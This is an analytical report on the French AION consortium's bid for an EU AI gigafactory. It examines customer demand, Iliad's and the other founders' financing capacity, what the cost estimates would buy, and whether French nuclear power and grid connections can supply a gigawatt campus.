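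Others were more positive. Björn Ommer, a professor of computer vision in Munich, had spoken to some firms that saw clear value in the programme and others that did not. Connect Europe, which lobbies for telecoms companies, argued that technology companies often have to build capacity before customers ask for it. But it also wanted measures, including "buy European" rules, to make sure the gigafactories got enough business.

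One argument from these interviews is out of date. Bienert thought language models were reaching a plateau, and Philip Piatkiewicz of a European AI research association said many researchers expected one. Models have improved greatly since then, and companies can use them for much more work. It is still unclear who would pay to train such models in Europe.

Tim Höttges, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, has said his company will take part only if industrial and government customers guarantee demand, The Next Web reported. Deutsche Telekom already sells computing to large German companies and has been building an AI cloud in Germany with about 10,000 Nvidia chips, so its caution seems to be about the size of a gigafactory and not about AI computing in general. Höttges also has a reason to sound cautious, since his company would benefit if governments promised to buy more.

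In the blog post *AI Gigafactory*, the chief executive of the French cloud company OVHcloud estimated that a site with at least €600 million of GPUs would need annual revenue of €300–400 million to break even. The EU and France would spend €200 million over five years, or €40 million a year, so public orders would bring in only 10 to 15 percent of the revenue needed. He did not count the second phase, in which public bodies may spend up to €800 million more.

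He also argued that France alone has too few customers and that an operator has to sell across Europe. AION's sites would all be in France, but it could still sell to customers elsewhere. The blog post gives no figures for French demand. OVHcloud also competes with Scaleway, so its view of AION's market is not neutral.

In the same post, however, he wrote that the quantity of GPUs and the revenue expected of a gigafactory fit OVHcloud's own plans up to 2030. The company evidently expects customers for about that much computing power in the next few years. It objects to the terms of the programme, such as the large single site.

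### Capacity that companies are building anyway

Investment decisions are better evidence than interviews because companies lose money if they are wrong. Several are building AI data centres in Europe without waiting for the EU:

- Mistral is building in Sweden and near Paris.
- The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building a data centre south of Berlin. It had considered leading a German gigafactory bid, but the long and complex tender dampened its interest.
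- České Radiokomunikace is already building near Prague and will open its data centre even if its gigafactory bid fails, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*.

These projects suggest that demand is growing, but they also make it harder for AION to find customers. Mistral, the clearest case, needs enough computing power to justify two data centres, which weakens the claim that Europe has no use for large numbers of chips. But owning chips reduces the number Mistral has to rent.

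Mistral could still become a customer. Kyosovska and Renda list it among the users of European sites run by CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs. A developer can own enough chips for its regular work and rent more for a large training run or a sudden rise in use. Such a customer would give AION less reliable income than one that depended on it entirely.

AION would also compete with a lot of other capacity in France. OVHcloud says it has 250 megawatts available for GPUs now, two and a half times AION's first phase. President Macron wrote on 1 December 2026 that data centre projects in France had reserved 25 gigawatts of power, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025. Enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026) reproduced his post. Developers often reserve more power than they use, and some of these data centres will not be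 for AI. But building only a quarter of the 25 gigawatts would add as much capacity as six AIONs at full size.

Competition mainly affects the price. A data centre's costs are largely fixed, so an operator that sells only half its hours has to charge about twice as much per hour to cover them. Customers can then go to a cheaper provider. AION's main competitors would include CoreWeave and similar companies, known as neoclouds. The Bertelsmann Stiftung found that neoclouds tend to expand quickly and often charge comparatively low prices. It advised gigafactories to offer more than chips, such as ready-made software and help for new users.

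### Training and inference

The November 2026 complaint that the tender requires an equal split between training and inference, when actual demand is closer to 30/70, comes from second-hand reports. Fakti.bg credited the story to a portal called "Reporter", apparently a mistranslation of Rapporteur, a news site. *El tropiezo de la UE en un frente* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, relays the same interviews with three people involved in preparing bids, attributes them to Rapporteur and links to its article of 30 November. The 30/70 estimate appears in Fakti.bg's account but not in RT's.

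Both retellings also wrongly state that public money covers only AI chips, when the tender also counts other equipment and some software. The 30/70 split is best treated as the rough opinion of unnamed experts, since neither account explains how they arrived at it or whether it refers to Europe or the world.

The equal division of public hours in Lot 1, if that is what the experts meant, does not separate training from inference, because customers can also run finished models on the hardware they rent. It would apply to only about 1 percent of the hours in AION's first phase.

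More importantly, inference is becoming a larger part of the market. Techzine described this shift in May and noted that cloud and chip companies were starting to use different hardware for inference and training. The shift is good for total demand because inference brings in steadier income than training.

Inference is the fastest-growing part of the market, but that growth does not clearly favour a gigafactory. Few sites in Europe have enough connected chips to train a large model from scratch, while many smaller sites can handle inference. AION's size would therefore help most with training large models, which has only one large European customer, and much less with inference.

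A later CEPS commentary, *The EU’s (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025), suggested that the EU reconsider using gigafactories for inference at all. Chatbot users want quick replies, so it helps to have the computer nearby, but the cheapest land and power are often in remote areas. This objection is weaker for AION because its likely sites are mostly near Paris, close to many potential customers. Distance also matters less when a model works on a task for several minutes, because a network delay of a few hundredths of a second makes no difference.

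AION's plan to use several sites also suits inference. OVHcloud's chief executive prefers to run it on several independent sites, so that a failure at one does not stop the service. The tender sets a minimum for the largest site in phase two, but AION could still spread the rest of its capacity across other sites.

### The Paris announcements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought European leaders and technology companies together in Paris. Eight European groups then promised to work together on AI (Euronews, *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit*, 2026): Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. These are not AION's eight founders, and only Nokia is also an AION partner.

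Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML plan to develop European computing capacity for advanced AI models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop models for vehicle design and safety simulations, and Airbus and Mistral will use AI to work on lower-emission aircraft. The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030–2035.

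This is the industrial use of AI that critics of the gigafactories had called for, and the companies include SAP and Siemens, whose chief executives had doubted the need for new data centres. The plans therefore make it more likely that European industry will need a lot of computing power, but it may not rent any from AION. Mistral and ASML could meet the demand with their own capacity. Macron also said the projects did not yet have budgets or timetables, according to УНН.

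Seven countries, including France and Germany, launched a separate project the same day to create a non-profit research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Private partners have promised it €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering support, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews. The seven governments are also considering giving it 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years.

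That would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the hours are comparable to H100 hours, they would equal about 8 percent of the capacity of AION's first phase. They would also be more than seven times what the public orders in that phase would buy each year at €3 an hour. This is the largest specific block of new demand in the Paris plans.

However, AION may not benefit from it. The governments have not named the sites, but they intend to reserve time on public machines, which suggests that much of the computing power would come from supercomputers and AI factories. Since they also want to use computing power available at European level, they could perhaps include hours they buy from gigafactories, but this would only redistribute public orders.

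### Long-term contracts

The best evidence of demand would be the share of AION's capacity that customers have agreed to pay for under long-term contracts. The Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that large cloud companies commonly lease space in unfinished data centres, which lets the builder confirm demand before spending all the money. The foundation recommended that gigafactory bids include projected workloads and commitments from users.

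A European provider can win large computing contracts. Nscale, a British AI cloud company, has agreed a $3.5 billion deal with the American robot maker Figure, according to a headline on Compute Forecast's *AI Infrastructure Funding Won’t Reward Every Data Center*. Scaleway has so far reported expressions of interest for AION.

The terms of a contract matter as much as its headline value. A lender would want to know whether the customer has to pay even if it does not use the chips, whether it could still pay after a bad year, and when it may cancel. Length matters too, since a one-year contract would leave AION looking for a new customer while most of the cost of the chips was still unpaid.

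AION could have enough customers to start with its first 100 megawatts without having shown that anyone needs the other 900. Five-year contracts for 60 megawatts, for example, would cover 60 percent of the first phase, enough to make a strong case for building it, but only 6 percent of the full gigawatt.

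## Does the money add up, from Iliad's €4 billion to the public share?

AION's founders have not published a financing plan. They estimate the cost at about €10 billion, but only Iliad has publicly offered a sum towards it, and the EU tender limits how much public bodies can add. Investors and banks would have to supply the rest. €10 billion looks too low for a gigawatt of working computers, though it could pay for the buildings alone or for a much smaller site with chips.

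### Iliad's offer

Thomas Reynaud, Iliad's chief executive, gave the €4 billion figure at the press conference in May. Maddyness' *Iliad brings Orange, EDF, Hugging Face, Kyutai, Quandela and Artefact together* (2026) called it an "envelope" that Iliad was prepared to commit, and Crellin and Marchandon wrote that the company was ready to deploy it. Other reports, including Boursorama's *Un consortium français veut financer un vaste centre de données* and ICTbusiness' *French Consortium to Bid for EU Funds for AI Gigafactory*, described it as a maximum. According to LeMagIT, Iliad will invest only if the French bid wins.

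The founders' press release, which EDF also published, does not mention the €4 billion. In it, Reynaud says only that Iliad "intends to contribute fully to the project". The figure is therefore best understood as a conditional statement of intent, and probably a ceiling.

No report gives a period for Iliad's €4 billion investment. Spread over five years, it would be €800 million a year, and over ten years, €400 million. The longer period is possible because the founders have not set a date for reaching the full gigawatt.

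It is also unclear which of Iliad's companies would spend the money. Crellin and Marchandon mention Scaleway, the cloud subsidiary, as does Boursorama, and NEI Magazine reported that Scaleway would put up to €4 billion into GPU clusters. But Opcore, Iliad's joint venture with InfraVia, plans to invest about the same amount at Montereau, one of AION's likely sites. EDF (2025) announced that plan six months before the AION press conference. The two sums could be the same money counted twice.

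If they are, Iliad would contribute much less than €4 billion. The law firm Linklaters, which advised InfraVia on buying half of Opcore, said bank loans would cover up to 75 percent of Opcore's investment needs. If that also holds for Montereau, the shareholders would have to provide €1 billion, and Iliad's half would be €500 million. The reports that name Scaleway suggest two separate investments, with Opcore paying for a building and Scaleway for the chips, but Iliad has not confirmed this.

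Iliad has combined existing plans into one large figure before. In February 2025 it announced €3 billion for AI, which *Iliad to spend €3 billion on AI* (Lennighan, 2025) described as investment already under way. Opcore was to spend €2.5 billion of it, according to RCR Wireless' *Iliad Group commits $3 billion to AI investment*.

### What Iliad can afford

The table compares the €4 billion with Iliad's accounts. The 2025 figures come from Quartr's *Iliad S.A (ILIAD) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) and the debt figure from ChannelNews' *Iliad accélère sa croissance malgré des recrutements d’abonnés modestes*. Operating earnings are EBITDAaL, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation but after lease costs.

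| Measure | Amount | €4 billion in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | €10.35 billion | 39% |
| Operating earnings, 2025 | €4.04 billion | About one year's worth |
| Investment, 2025 | €1.79 billion | More than two years' worth |
| Free cash flow to shareholders, 2025 | €1.4 billion | Almost three years' worth |
| Net debt, September 2026 | €8.70 billion | 46% |

Iliad could probably pay €4 billion over five years or more, but not out of one year's cash. It has built most of its fibre and 5G networks, so its other investment is falling, by 11.5 percent in 2025 and 8.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Its net debt fell by more than €700 million in those nine months. The three main credit rating agencies raised their ratings of the group during 2026, according to Key4biz's *iliad, fatturato +10% a più di un miliardo in primi nove mesi*.

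If Iliad borrowed the whole €4 billion, its net debt would rise from 2.1 to about 3 times its annual operating earnings. That ratio would not be unusual for a telecoms company with steady income from subscribers.

Buying SFR would strain Iliad's finances more than AION would. On 6 June 2026, less than three weeks after the AION announcement, Iliad, Orange and Bouygues Telecom signed a memorandum to buy SFR, their French competitor, for €20.35 billion. Iliad's share is €6.2 billion, and it has secured €6.5 billion in financing for the deal, according to Quartr's *Iliad S.A (ILIAD) Acquisition presentation summary*. The companies expect to complete the purchase in the second half of 2027, when AION would be building its first phase if it had won. Together, €4 billion for AION and €6.2 billion for SFR would take Iliad's debt to about 4.5 times its present earnings, though the real ratio would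 be lower because Iliad would also gain earnings from its part of SFR.

Iliad has not announced any loans for AION. In its November results, the group still described itself as committed to the gigafactory project through Scaleway, according to Key4biz, whose account does not mention the €4 billion.

In August Iliad declined to publish precise figures for its subsidiary Scaleway, saying only that its cloud business had grown by 50 percent, according to *« Deux ans et demi pour autoriser un data center IA en France »* (Lellouche, 2026). Without Scaleway's revenue or profit, outsiders cannot tell how much of a €4 billion investment it could pay for itself and how much Iliad would have to cover.

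### Ardian, the banks and the other founders

Ardian's Benoît Gaillochet told Crellin and Marchandon that he expected the money to come from private investors, including Ardian, and from bank loans and EU funds. He did not say how much Ardian would invest. The firm manages or advises on $200 billion, but that money belongs to more than 1,900 clients, so the total is a poor guide to how much one of its funds could invest in one project.

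Ardian's most specific plan is the Verne campus, and AION would probably use only part of it. Infrastructure investors usually look for assets that earn a steady income for decades. Buildings and grid connections fit that much better than chips do, so Ardian's natural role would be to finance the sites.

The other founders have not announced a sum, although three of them are larger than Iliad:

- **EDF** has about eleven times Iliad's revenue. It may contribute land and access to the grid instead of cash.
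- **Orange** had revenue of €40.4 billion in 2025. It will need €5.6 billion for its share of SFR, according to TelecomLead's *Bouygues Telecom, Orange, and Free Sign €20.35 bn SFR Acquisition Deal*.
- **Capgemini** had revenue of €22.5 billion. It promised its experience and its global network.
- **Bull and Artefact** are too small to finance much of the project. Bull's annual revenue is about 7 percent of AION's estimated cost, and Artefact is a consulting firm with 2,000 experts. Both would more likely earn money from AION as suppliers.

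LeMagIT reported that every partner would have to contribute, but not whether the contribution had to be money. A supplier could also offer equipment on favourable terms, and a partner bank such as Crédit Agricole could lend to the project or buy computing time.

If Iliad invested its full €4 billion, the founders would still need about €6 billion. How hard that would be to raise depends on how much banks lend. If they lent 75 percent of the cost, as they may for Opcore, AION would need only €2.5 billion from its shareholders, less than Iliad alone has offered. If they lent half, it would need €5 billion, and the other founders or outside investors would have to contribute at least €1 billion.

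AION probably can't expect loan terms as generous as Opcore's. Opcore's lenders provided €650 million to build large data centres for the hyperscale market, according to the law firm White & Case. Tenants in that market usually sign long leases and bring their own computers. AION also plans to rent out computing power, so its lenders would have to accept the risk of the chips as well as the buildings.

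### The public contribution

Public orders would total at most €1 billion (a tenth of AION's estimated cost) in Lot 1 or €2 billion (a fifth) in Lot 2. Most of that money depends on the next EU budget.

AION has not named its lot, but France's planned contribution suggests it would bid in Lot 1. France plans to contribute €100 million on top of its own AI programmes, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. That equals the EU's maximum for the first phase of a Lot 1 project and is half its maximum in Lot 2.

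The €100 million France has announced so far does not cover the second phase. To receive all of the EU's money for that phase, France and any partner countries would have to provide at least another €400 million.

Reynaud hoped for "several hundred million euros in public orders" from the Commission and the French government together. The first phase would bring €200 million, somewhat less than he wanted. A fully funded second phase would raise the total to €1 billion, so his hope is realistic, but it depends on money that neither the EU nor France has yet promised.

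In Lot 1, AION could receive at most €500 million from the EU, or 5 percent of its estimated cost. Gaillochet's remark that AION could cost as much as half of the EU's €20 billion fund can make this share look far larger. Boursorama reported that the project could represent nearly half of the fund, which readers could easily take to mean that AION would receive about €10 billion.

The caps in euros greatly reduce the public funding AION could receive. Without them, a 34 percent public share of a €10 billion project made up entirely of computing equipment would be €3.4 billion, but Lot 1 limits it to €1 billion.

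### What €10 billion can buy

The table compares AION's estimate of €10 million per megawatt with other projects and estimates. Telefónica leads the Spanish gigafactory bid, at Móra la Nova in Catalonia. According to the supercomputing specialist Glenn K. Lockwood, the project has a budget of €4 billion and would start at 54 megawatts, with an option to expand to 179.

| Project or estimate | Cost | Power | Cost per megawatt | Chips included? |
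|---|---|---|---|---|
| AION at full size | €10 billion | 1,000 MW | €10 million | Not stated |
| Ardian and Verne campus | Up to €5 billion | 500 MW | €10 million | Not mentioned |
| Orange and Morrison venture | €3 billion | About 360 MW added | About €8 million | Not mentioned |
| EuroHPC's minimum for a gigafactory | €4–5 billion | 120–150 MW | About €33 million | Yes |
| Campus IA at Fouju | €50 billion | 1,400 MW | About €36 million | Probably |
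| Arthur Mensch's estimate | $50 billion over five years | 1,000 MW | About €43 million | Probably |
| Spanish gigafactory bid | €4 billion | 54–179 MW | €22–74 million | Probably |

A building with power and cooling costs €8–10 million per megawatt, and a site that includes the computers seems to cost three to four times as much. AION's estimate is in line with the cost of the building alone, although AION's purpose is to sell computing power.

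The higher figures are rough. EuroHPC gave its cost estimate separately from the minimum power requirements, so dividing one by the other assumes they describe the same site. Mensch's estimate may include running costs. His company also backs Campus IA, so those two figures may not be independent. The Spanish range is wide because the €4 billion could cover either the first 54 megawatts or the whole expansion. But all the higher figures are at least twice AION's cost per megawatt, and such errors are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

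At €33–43 million per megawatt, €10 billion would pay for about 230 to 300 megawatts of complete computing capacity. That would have been enough for the 200 megawatts in Scaleway's 2025 proposal. A complete gigawatt would cost €33–43 billion, and the public maximum of €1 billion in Lot 1 would cover only 2 to 3 percent of that.

The founders may have meant the €10 billion to cover mainly land, buildings and electrical equipment, with customers or later investors paying for most of the chips. NEI Magazine's account of Iliad's €4 billion suggests that the €10 billion would pay for a mixture of buildings and computers. If a building costs €10 million per megawatt, the computers inside it cost another €23–33 million per megawatt, so €4 billion spent on computers would equip about 120 to 170 megawatts. The remaining €6 billion would build about 600 megawatts of data centre space, most of it without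 computers.

The first phase is much easier to finance. A complete 100 megawatts would cost about €3.3–4.3 billion, so Iliad's €4 billion could pay for all or nearly all of it. Expanding to the 120 megawatts that Lot 1 requires would bring the cost to about €4–5 billion. Public orders of up to €1 billion, spread over several years, would then equal a fifth to a quarter of the investment.

### Why chips are hard to borrow against

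Over the usual five-year write-off period, €4 billion of chips would lose €800 million in value a year, about a fifth of Iliad's 2025 operating earnings.

The chips lose value long before they stop working. Each new generation does more calculations for the same money and electricity, so customers will pay less for an hour on an old chip. A Vera Rubin chip does the work of about seven H100s, which Nvidia introduced about four years earlier, so an operator has to charge far less for an hour on an H100 than for an hour on a Vera Rubin chip. A shortage of chips can slow the fall in prices, but an investor cannot count on one lasting five years.

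A site without customers therefore loses more income at the beginning than at the end. Suppose the price of computing falls by 25 percent a year. A chip in constant use would then earn about a third of its five-year income in the first year and about a tenth in the last. If AION took a year to find customers, it would lose that first third and could not recover it by staying busy later.

Lenders face a similar problem if the borrower stops paying. Suppose a bank lends €700 million towards €1 billion of chips, repaid in equal parts over five years, and the chips lose 40 percent of their value each year. After two years the operator still owes €420 million, but the chips would sell for only €360 million. If the operator then failed, the bank would lose money even if it found a buyer at once. The bank could expect to recover far more from a building with a good grid connection.

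A signed contract reduces this risk because the customer owes the same amount for several years, even after newer chips appear. The bank can then judge the customer's finances instead of guessing future prices.

Governments are reliable customers, but their order is small. OVHcloud's chief executive gave a break-even ratio that implies €4 billion of GPUs would need to bring in €2–2.7 billion a year, and the first phase of Lot 1 would provide at most 2 percent of that. Even if AION needed only half as much revenue, lenders would have to rely almost entirely on contracts with private customers.

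AION can limit the risk by preparing the sites first and buying chips in stages. Iliad's chief executive complained in August that authorising an AI data centre in France takes two and a half years, as Lellouche reported. The tender allows only 18 months between signing the contract and opening the first phase, so AION would have to start on a site that already had its permits or was close to getting them. It would also have to spend money on that site before knowing whether it had won.

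The consortium can delay buying chips for longer. Installing enough to use about a third of AION's first 100 megawatts would earn a Lot 1 bid the highest score for scale in the first phase. The consortium could promise that many and order the rest as customers signed contracts.

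## Can EDF and French nuclear power supply a gigawatt campus?

France generates far more electricity than AION would need, even at a full gigawatt. Getting that electricity to the right sites in time is harder, because a large new connection to the French grid can take longer than building the data centre. EDF could help with both supply and connection, since it runs the country's nuclear reactors and owns former power station sites close to high-voltage lines. EDF has not publicly promised AION a site, a quantity of power or a price.

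### A gigawatt compared with French output

A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). AION's first 100 megawatts would use 0.876 TWh. The table compares these amounts with figures from *Bilan électrique 2025 principaux résultats* (2026) and *Bilan du premier semestre 2026 et perspectives sur la sécurité d’approvisionnement* (2026), both by RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid. RTE's consumption figures are adjusted for the weather.

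| | 2025 | Share for 1 GW | Share for 100 MW | First half of 2026 | Share for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 547.5 TWh | 1.6% | 0.16% | 284.3 TWh | 1.5% |
| Nuclear output | 373.0 TWh | 2.3% | 0.23% | 189.8 TWh | 2.3% |
| Consumption | 451 TWh | 1.9% | 0.19% | 230.6 TWh | 1.9% |
| Net exports | 92.3 TWh | 9.5% | 0.95% | 51.0 TWh | 8.5% |

France could supply all of AION by exporting about a tenth less. It has this surplus partly because consumption in 2025 was still about 6 percent below its average for 2014–2019.

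AION would still be a very large customer by the standards of French data centres. Data centres connected directly to RTE's grid used a total of almost 1 TWh in 2025, and AION's first phase alone could use nearly as much.

A surplus over the year does not mean a surplus every hour. Demand peaked at 88 gigawatts in 2025, while RTE expected weekly peaks of about 51 gigawatts in a normal summer. Market prices were negative for 407 hours in the first half of 2026, when supply exceeded demand, but they reached €100 per megawatt-hour (MWh) or more for 1,807 hours in 2025. A data centre that runs day and night has to buy power in the expensive hours too.

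### Why the connection takes longer than the building

RTE is not worried about France's ability to generate enough electricity for data centres, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Les opérateurs de datacenters font face à des délais de raccordement*. The delays come from connecting large sites to the grid, because RTE first has to check that existing lines can carry the extra load, reinforce them if necessary and build a link to the site. Around Paris, that link is often about four kilometres long and crosses about four municipalities, at an average cost of €30 million, according to a study by the Institut Paris Region, the region's planning agency, summarised in Clubic's *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France*.

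Olivier Micheli, who heads the data centre company Data4, said in 2025 that the average wait for a grid connection had risen from two or three years to more than five, and sometimes seven. The planning agency found waits of up to nine years in the most congested parts of Île-de-France. *Securing Network Access*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, advises developers to allow seven to ten years under the standard procedure. Waits in Frankfurt and London are similar, at seven to ten years, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur.

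Many of the projects in the queue will never be built. By November 2026, projects had reserved 37 gigawatts on RTE's grid, including 21 gigawatts for data centres, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Les data centers représenteront 10 % de la consommation électrique française*. A year earlier, the total was about 30 gigawatts, with 14 for data centres. Thomas Veyrenc, a member of RTE's management board, said that some of these projects compete with each other and that far fewer will go ahead. The planning agency warned that companies can also use reservations to keep competitors off the grid. Even the data centres running in Île-de-France use only 20 to 40 percent of the power they have reserved.

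RTE is therefore moving from "first come, first served" to "first ready, first served", which puts projects with secured land and financial guarantees ahead of others. This could help AION at a site that one of its members is developing anyway, but not at one where investors will commit money only if AION wins the EU tender.

### The fast track

RTE also has a quicker connection procedure for the largest customers, which the energy regulator CRE approved on 7 May 2025 (CRE, *La Commission de régulation de l’énergie approuve la procédure de raccordement*, 2025). It covers sites of 400 megawatts to one gigawatt that the state has selected in advance, and connects them to the 400-kilovolt grid, the highest voltage in France, by 2028–2029. Applicants must show that their project is likely to go ahead, and they pay the extra cost. Slaughter and May estimates that the procedure cuts the wait to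 three or four years.

The first contract went to Campus IA, the Mistral-backed project at Fouju. RTE (2026) promised it 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 before the end of 2029, with equipment that could later carry 1,400. By October 2026 RTE had also identified fast-track projects at Montereau, at Escaudain near Valenciennes and at Le Bosquel near Amiens, according to *4,1 milliards d’euros* (2026), an article on RTE's investment budget. It was studying two more, near Amiens and at the port of Dunkirk.

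AION's first 100 megawatts would be too small to qualify for the fast track on their own, so they would have to be part of a larger campus. Montereau, one of AION's likely sites, would meet that condition because Opcore plans several hundred megawatts there. World Energy reported that the first part of Opcore's project, due in 2027, would use the fast track.

That date looks tight. At Fouju, RTE allowed about two years from the contract to first power. If Opcore signed a contract for Montereau at the end of 2026 and RTE worked at the same pace, electricity would arrive at the end of 2028. A consortium that signed with EuroHPC in mid-2027 would have to open its first phase at about the same time, so any delay to the connection could put AION in breach of its EuroHPC contract.

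RTE may already be behind its own plan. In February 2026 it had budgeted €20.9 million for fast-track work for the year, according to CRE's *Délibération de la Commission de régulation de l’énergie du 26 février 2026* (2026). The October article gives €11 million. The figures may not cover exactly the same work, but a fall of almost half suggests that some of the work has been delayed.

### EDF's former power station sites

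A data centre can draw electricity through the lines built to carry a power station's output. Reuters' *EDF, OpCore to develop 4-billion-euro data centre in France* (2025) describes reusing old power station sites as a growing practice in Europe, because the existing connections and industrial land save time and money. EDF told developers that its sites would shorten their projects "by several years", according to Data Center Dynamics' *EDF calls for expressions of interest from data center developers*.

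EDF began offering sites on 3 March 2025. It had identified four, with about two gigawatts of available power in total, and planned to add two more. These are the sites it has named since then:

| Site | Region | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montereau | Île-de-France | Several hundred MW | Exclusive talks with Opcore, announced November 2025 |
| Bouchain | Hauts-de-France | 400 MW | SoftBank is preferred bidder |
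| La Maxe and Richemont | Grand Est | Not stated | Among the first three sites offered in 2025 |
| Creys-Mépieu | Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes | Not stated | Offered on 3 July 2026 |

EDF has also chosen the French data centre company Eclairion for one of its sites, according to BeBeez's *EDF selects SoftBank and Eclairion to deliver AI data center projects* (2026).

EDF keeps the land at Bouchain and Creys-Mépieu and grants a long building lease. It chooses tenants by criteria that EDF (2026) calls "objective, transparent and non-discriminatory", such as financial strength. EDF may therefore have little freedom to reserve a site for AION just because EDF is a founder. At Bouchain it preferred SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that is not part of AION. Montereau is the only site in the programme with a known link to AION, through Opcore's co-owner Iliad.

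An old connection does not remove the need for new work, either, since the data centre at Montereau still needs RTE's fast track.

### Competition for French power

SoftBank's plans extend beyond Bouchain. It has committed to develop five gigawatts of AI data centres in France for up to €75 billion, starting with 3.1 gigawatts in Hauts-de-France, according to Stanciuc's *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (2026). Club des 500's *Data centers d'IA* (2026) reported that Google plans 500 megawatts at Châteauroux in central France. The Canadian investor Brookfield is increasing its spending on French data centres.

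The SoftBank, Campus IA, Google and AION projects would together need 7.9 gigawatts at full size. Running nonstop, they would use 69 TWh a year, or three-quarters of France's net exports in 2025. That surplus could easily supply AION alone, but not every project in the queue. The 21 gigawatts of data centres with grid rights would use 184 TWh a year, twice the exports.

The data centre industry expects much less. A study for its trade association, France Datacenter, forecasts 4.3 gigawatts of computing equipment in France in 2035, 30 percent of it for AI. That is about 1.3 gigawatts, not counting cooling, or roughly a quarter of SoftBank's plan. Either the forecast is far too low or developers will build only a small part of what they have announced. If the forecast is right, AION at full size would be most of the French AI market in 2035 and would have more trouble finding customers than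 power.

Competition for grid capacity varies by area. SoftBank is concentrating in Hauts-de-France, where Escaudain, Le Bosquel and both sites still under study are located. AION's likely sites are mostly around Paris, so its closest competitor is Campus IA. RTE plans to add five gigawatts of connection capacity in five medium-sized industrial zones, one of them in southern Île-de-France, according to Review Energy's *France to invest 8 billion by 2030 to accelerate grid connections*.

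### Buying nuclear power after ARENH

Until the end of 2025, ARENH (regulated access to historic nuclear electricity) required EDF to sell up to 100 TWh of nuclear power a year to competing suppliers at €42 per MWh. Those suppliers' customers, including data centres, got part of the benefit. EDF now sells this electricity at market prices or under contracts it negotiates with buyers.

A data centre company has several ways to buy power:

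- It can pay market prices through a supplier and fix some of them a year or more ahead.
- It can sign a contract for four or five years.
- It can sign a nuclear production allocation contract (CAPN) with EDF for 10 to 15 years, which gives it a share of the reactors' output in return for a share of their costs and risks.
- It can buy from wind or solar farms under long-term agreements. The American company Equinix has signed seven in France, for more than 100 megawatts over 20 years.

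EDF does not publish the price of its allocation contracts. In February 2025 it was aiming for an average of €70 per MWh over 15 years, before taxes and grid charges, according to LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France*. Régis Castagné, who runs Equinix in France, questioned how useful that figure was, because the rules behind it expired at the end of 2025 and Equinix invests over 30 years.

At €70 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year would cost €613 million, and the first 100 megawatts would cost €61 million. In the first half of 2026, electricity for delivery in 2027 traded at an average of €54, which would lower the cost of the gigawatt to €473 million. A long contract at €70 would therefore cost €140 million a year more than buying at the market price, but it would protect against a price shock like the one in 2022. Many reactors were out of service that year and gas was scarce,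 and the French price averaged €275.9. At that price, a year's supply for one gigawatt would have cost €2.4 billion.

Data4 was the first data centre operator to sign an allocation contract, according to Power Technology. It gets 40 megawatts for 12 years, starting in 2026, and expects about 230 gigawatt-hours a year. That is about 66 percent of the 350 gigawatt-hours that 40 megawatts would produce running nonstop. French reactors achieved a similar 68 percent in 2025, which suggests that the customer receives a share of their actual output and gets less when reactors shut down.

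On the same terms, an allocation of one gigawatt would give AION about 5.75 TWh a year. AION would have to buy the remaining 3 TWh it needs elsewhere, or reserve about 1.5 gigawatts of reactor capacity instead of one.

AION's founders have not announced any supply contract. At full size, the project would use about 38 times as much electricity as Data4 gets from its contract. EDF could contribute to the project by offering AION a low price, but because the state owns EDF, charging AION less than other customers could raise questions under EU state aid rules.

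### "Abundant, competitive, sovereign and low-carbon"

AION's founders described French electricity in these words in May, as translated in World Nuclear News' *EDF joins alliance to support AI Gigafactory bid*. The English press release uses "affordable" instead of "competitive".

France has abundant electricity today, but that depends on its reactors. In 2022, EDF shut many of them to inspect and repair cracked pipes. Total French electricity output fell to 446 TWh that year, about 100 TWh less than in 2025, and France imported more electricity than it exported. Summer heat is a smaller problem. Rules on river temperatures force some reactors to reduce output or stop in hot weather, but RTE calls the lost volume minor, and France kept enough spare capacity during the record heat of June 2026. Heat can also cause local power cuts by damaging grid equipment and starting fires near power lines.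 These cuts are probably a greater risk to a single campus than a few idle reactors.

The reactors' age matters more over a long contract. Most French reactors started up between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. A 15-year contract signed in 2028 would run until 2043, when the oldest would be about 65. The first of the planned new EPR2 reactors are not due before the late 2030s, even in favourable scenarios, according to Club des 500. Demand for electricity is also expected to rise. Data centres could use 50 TWh a year by 2035, more than three times what they use now, according to the France Datacenter study, and electric cars, heat pumps and factories will also need more.

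Whether the price is "competitive" depends on what it is compared with. The table shows RTE's average market prices in the first half of 2026 for delivery in 2027.

| Country | Price per MWh | Yearly cost of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| France | €54 | €473 million |
| Spain | €57 | €499 million |
| Germany | €89 | €780 million |
| Italy | €101 | €885 million |

France has a clear advantage over Germany and Italy on electricity prices but hardly any over Spain, which also has a gigafactory bid. CEPS did not count France among the few countries with prices close to those in American and Chinese AI centres.

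Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI computing. The computers for a full gigawatt would cost roughly €23–33 billion, or €4.6–6.6 billion a year if AION wrote them off over five years. Choosing France over Germany would save €307 million a year on electricity, about 5 to 7 percent of that yearly cost. If finished computers sat idle for a month waiting for a grid connection, AION would lose more than it saves on electricity in a year.

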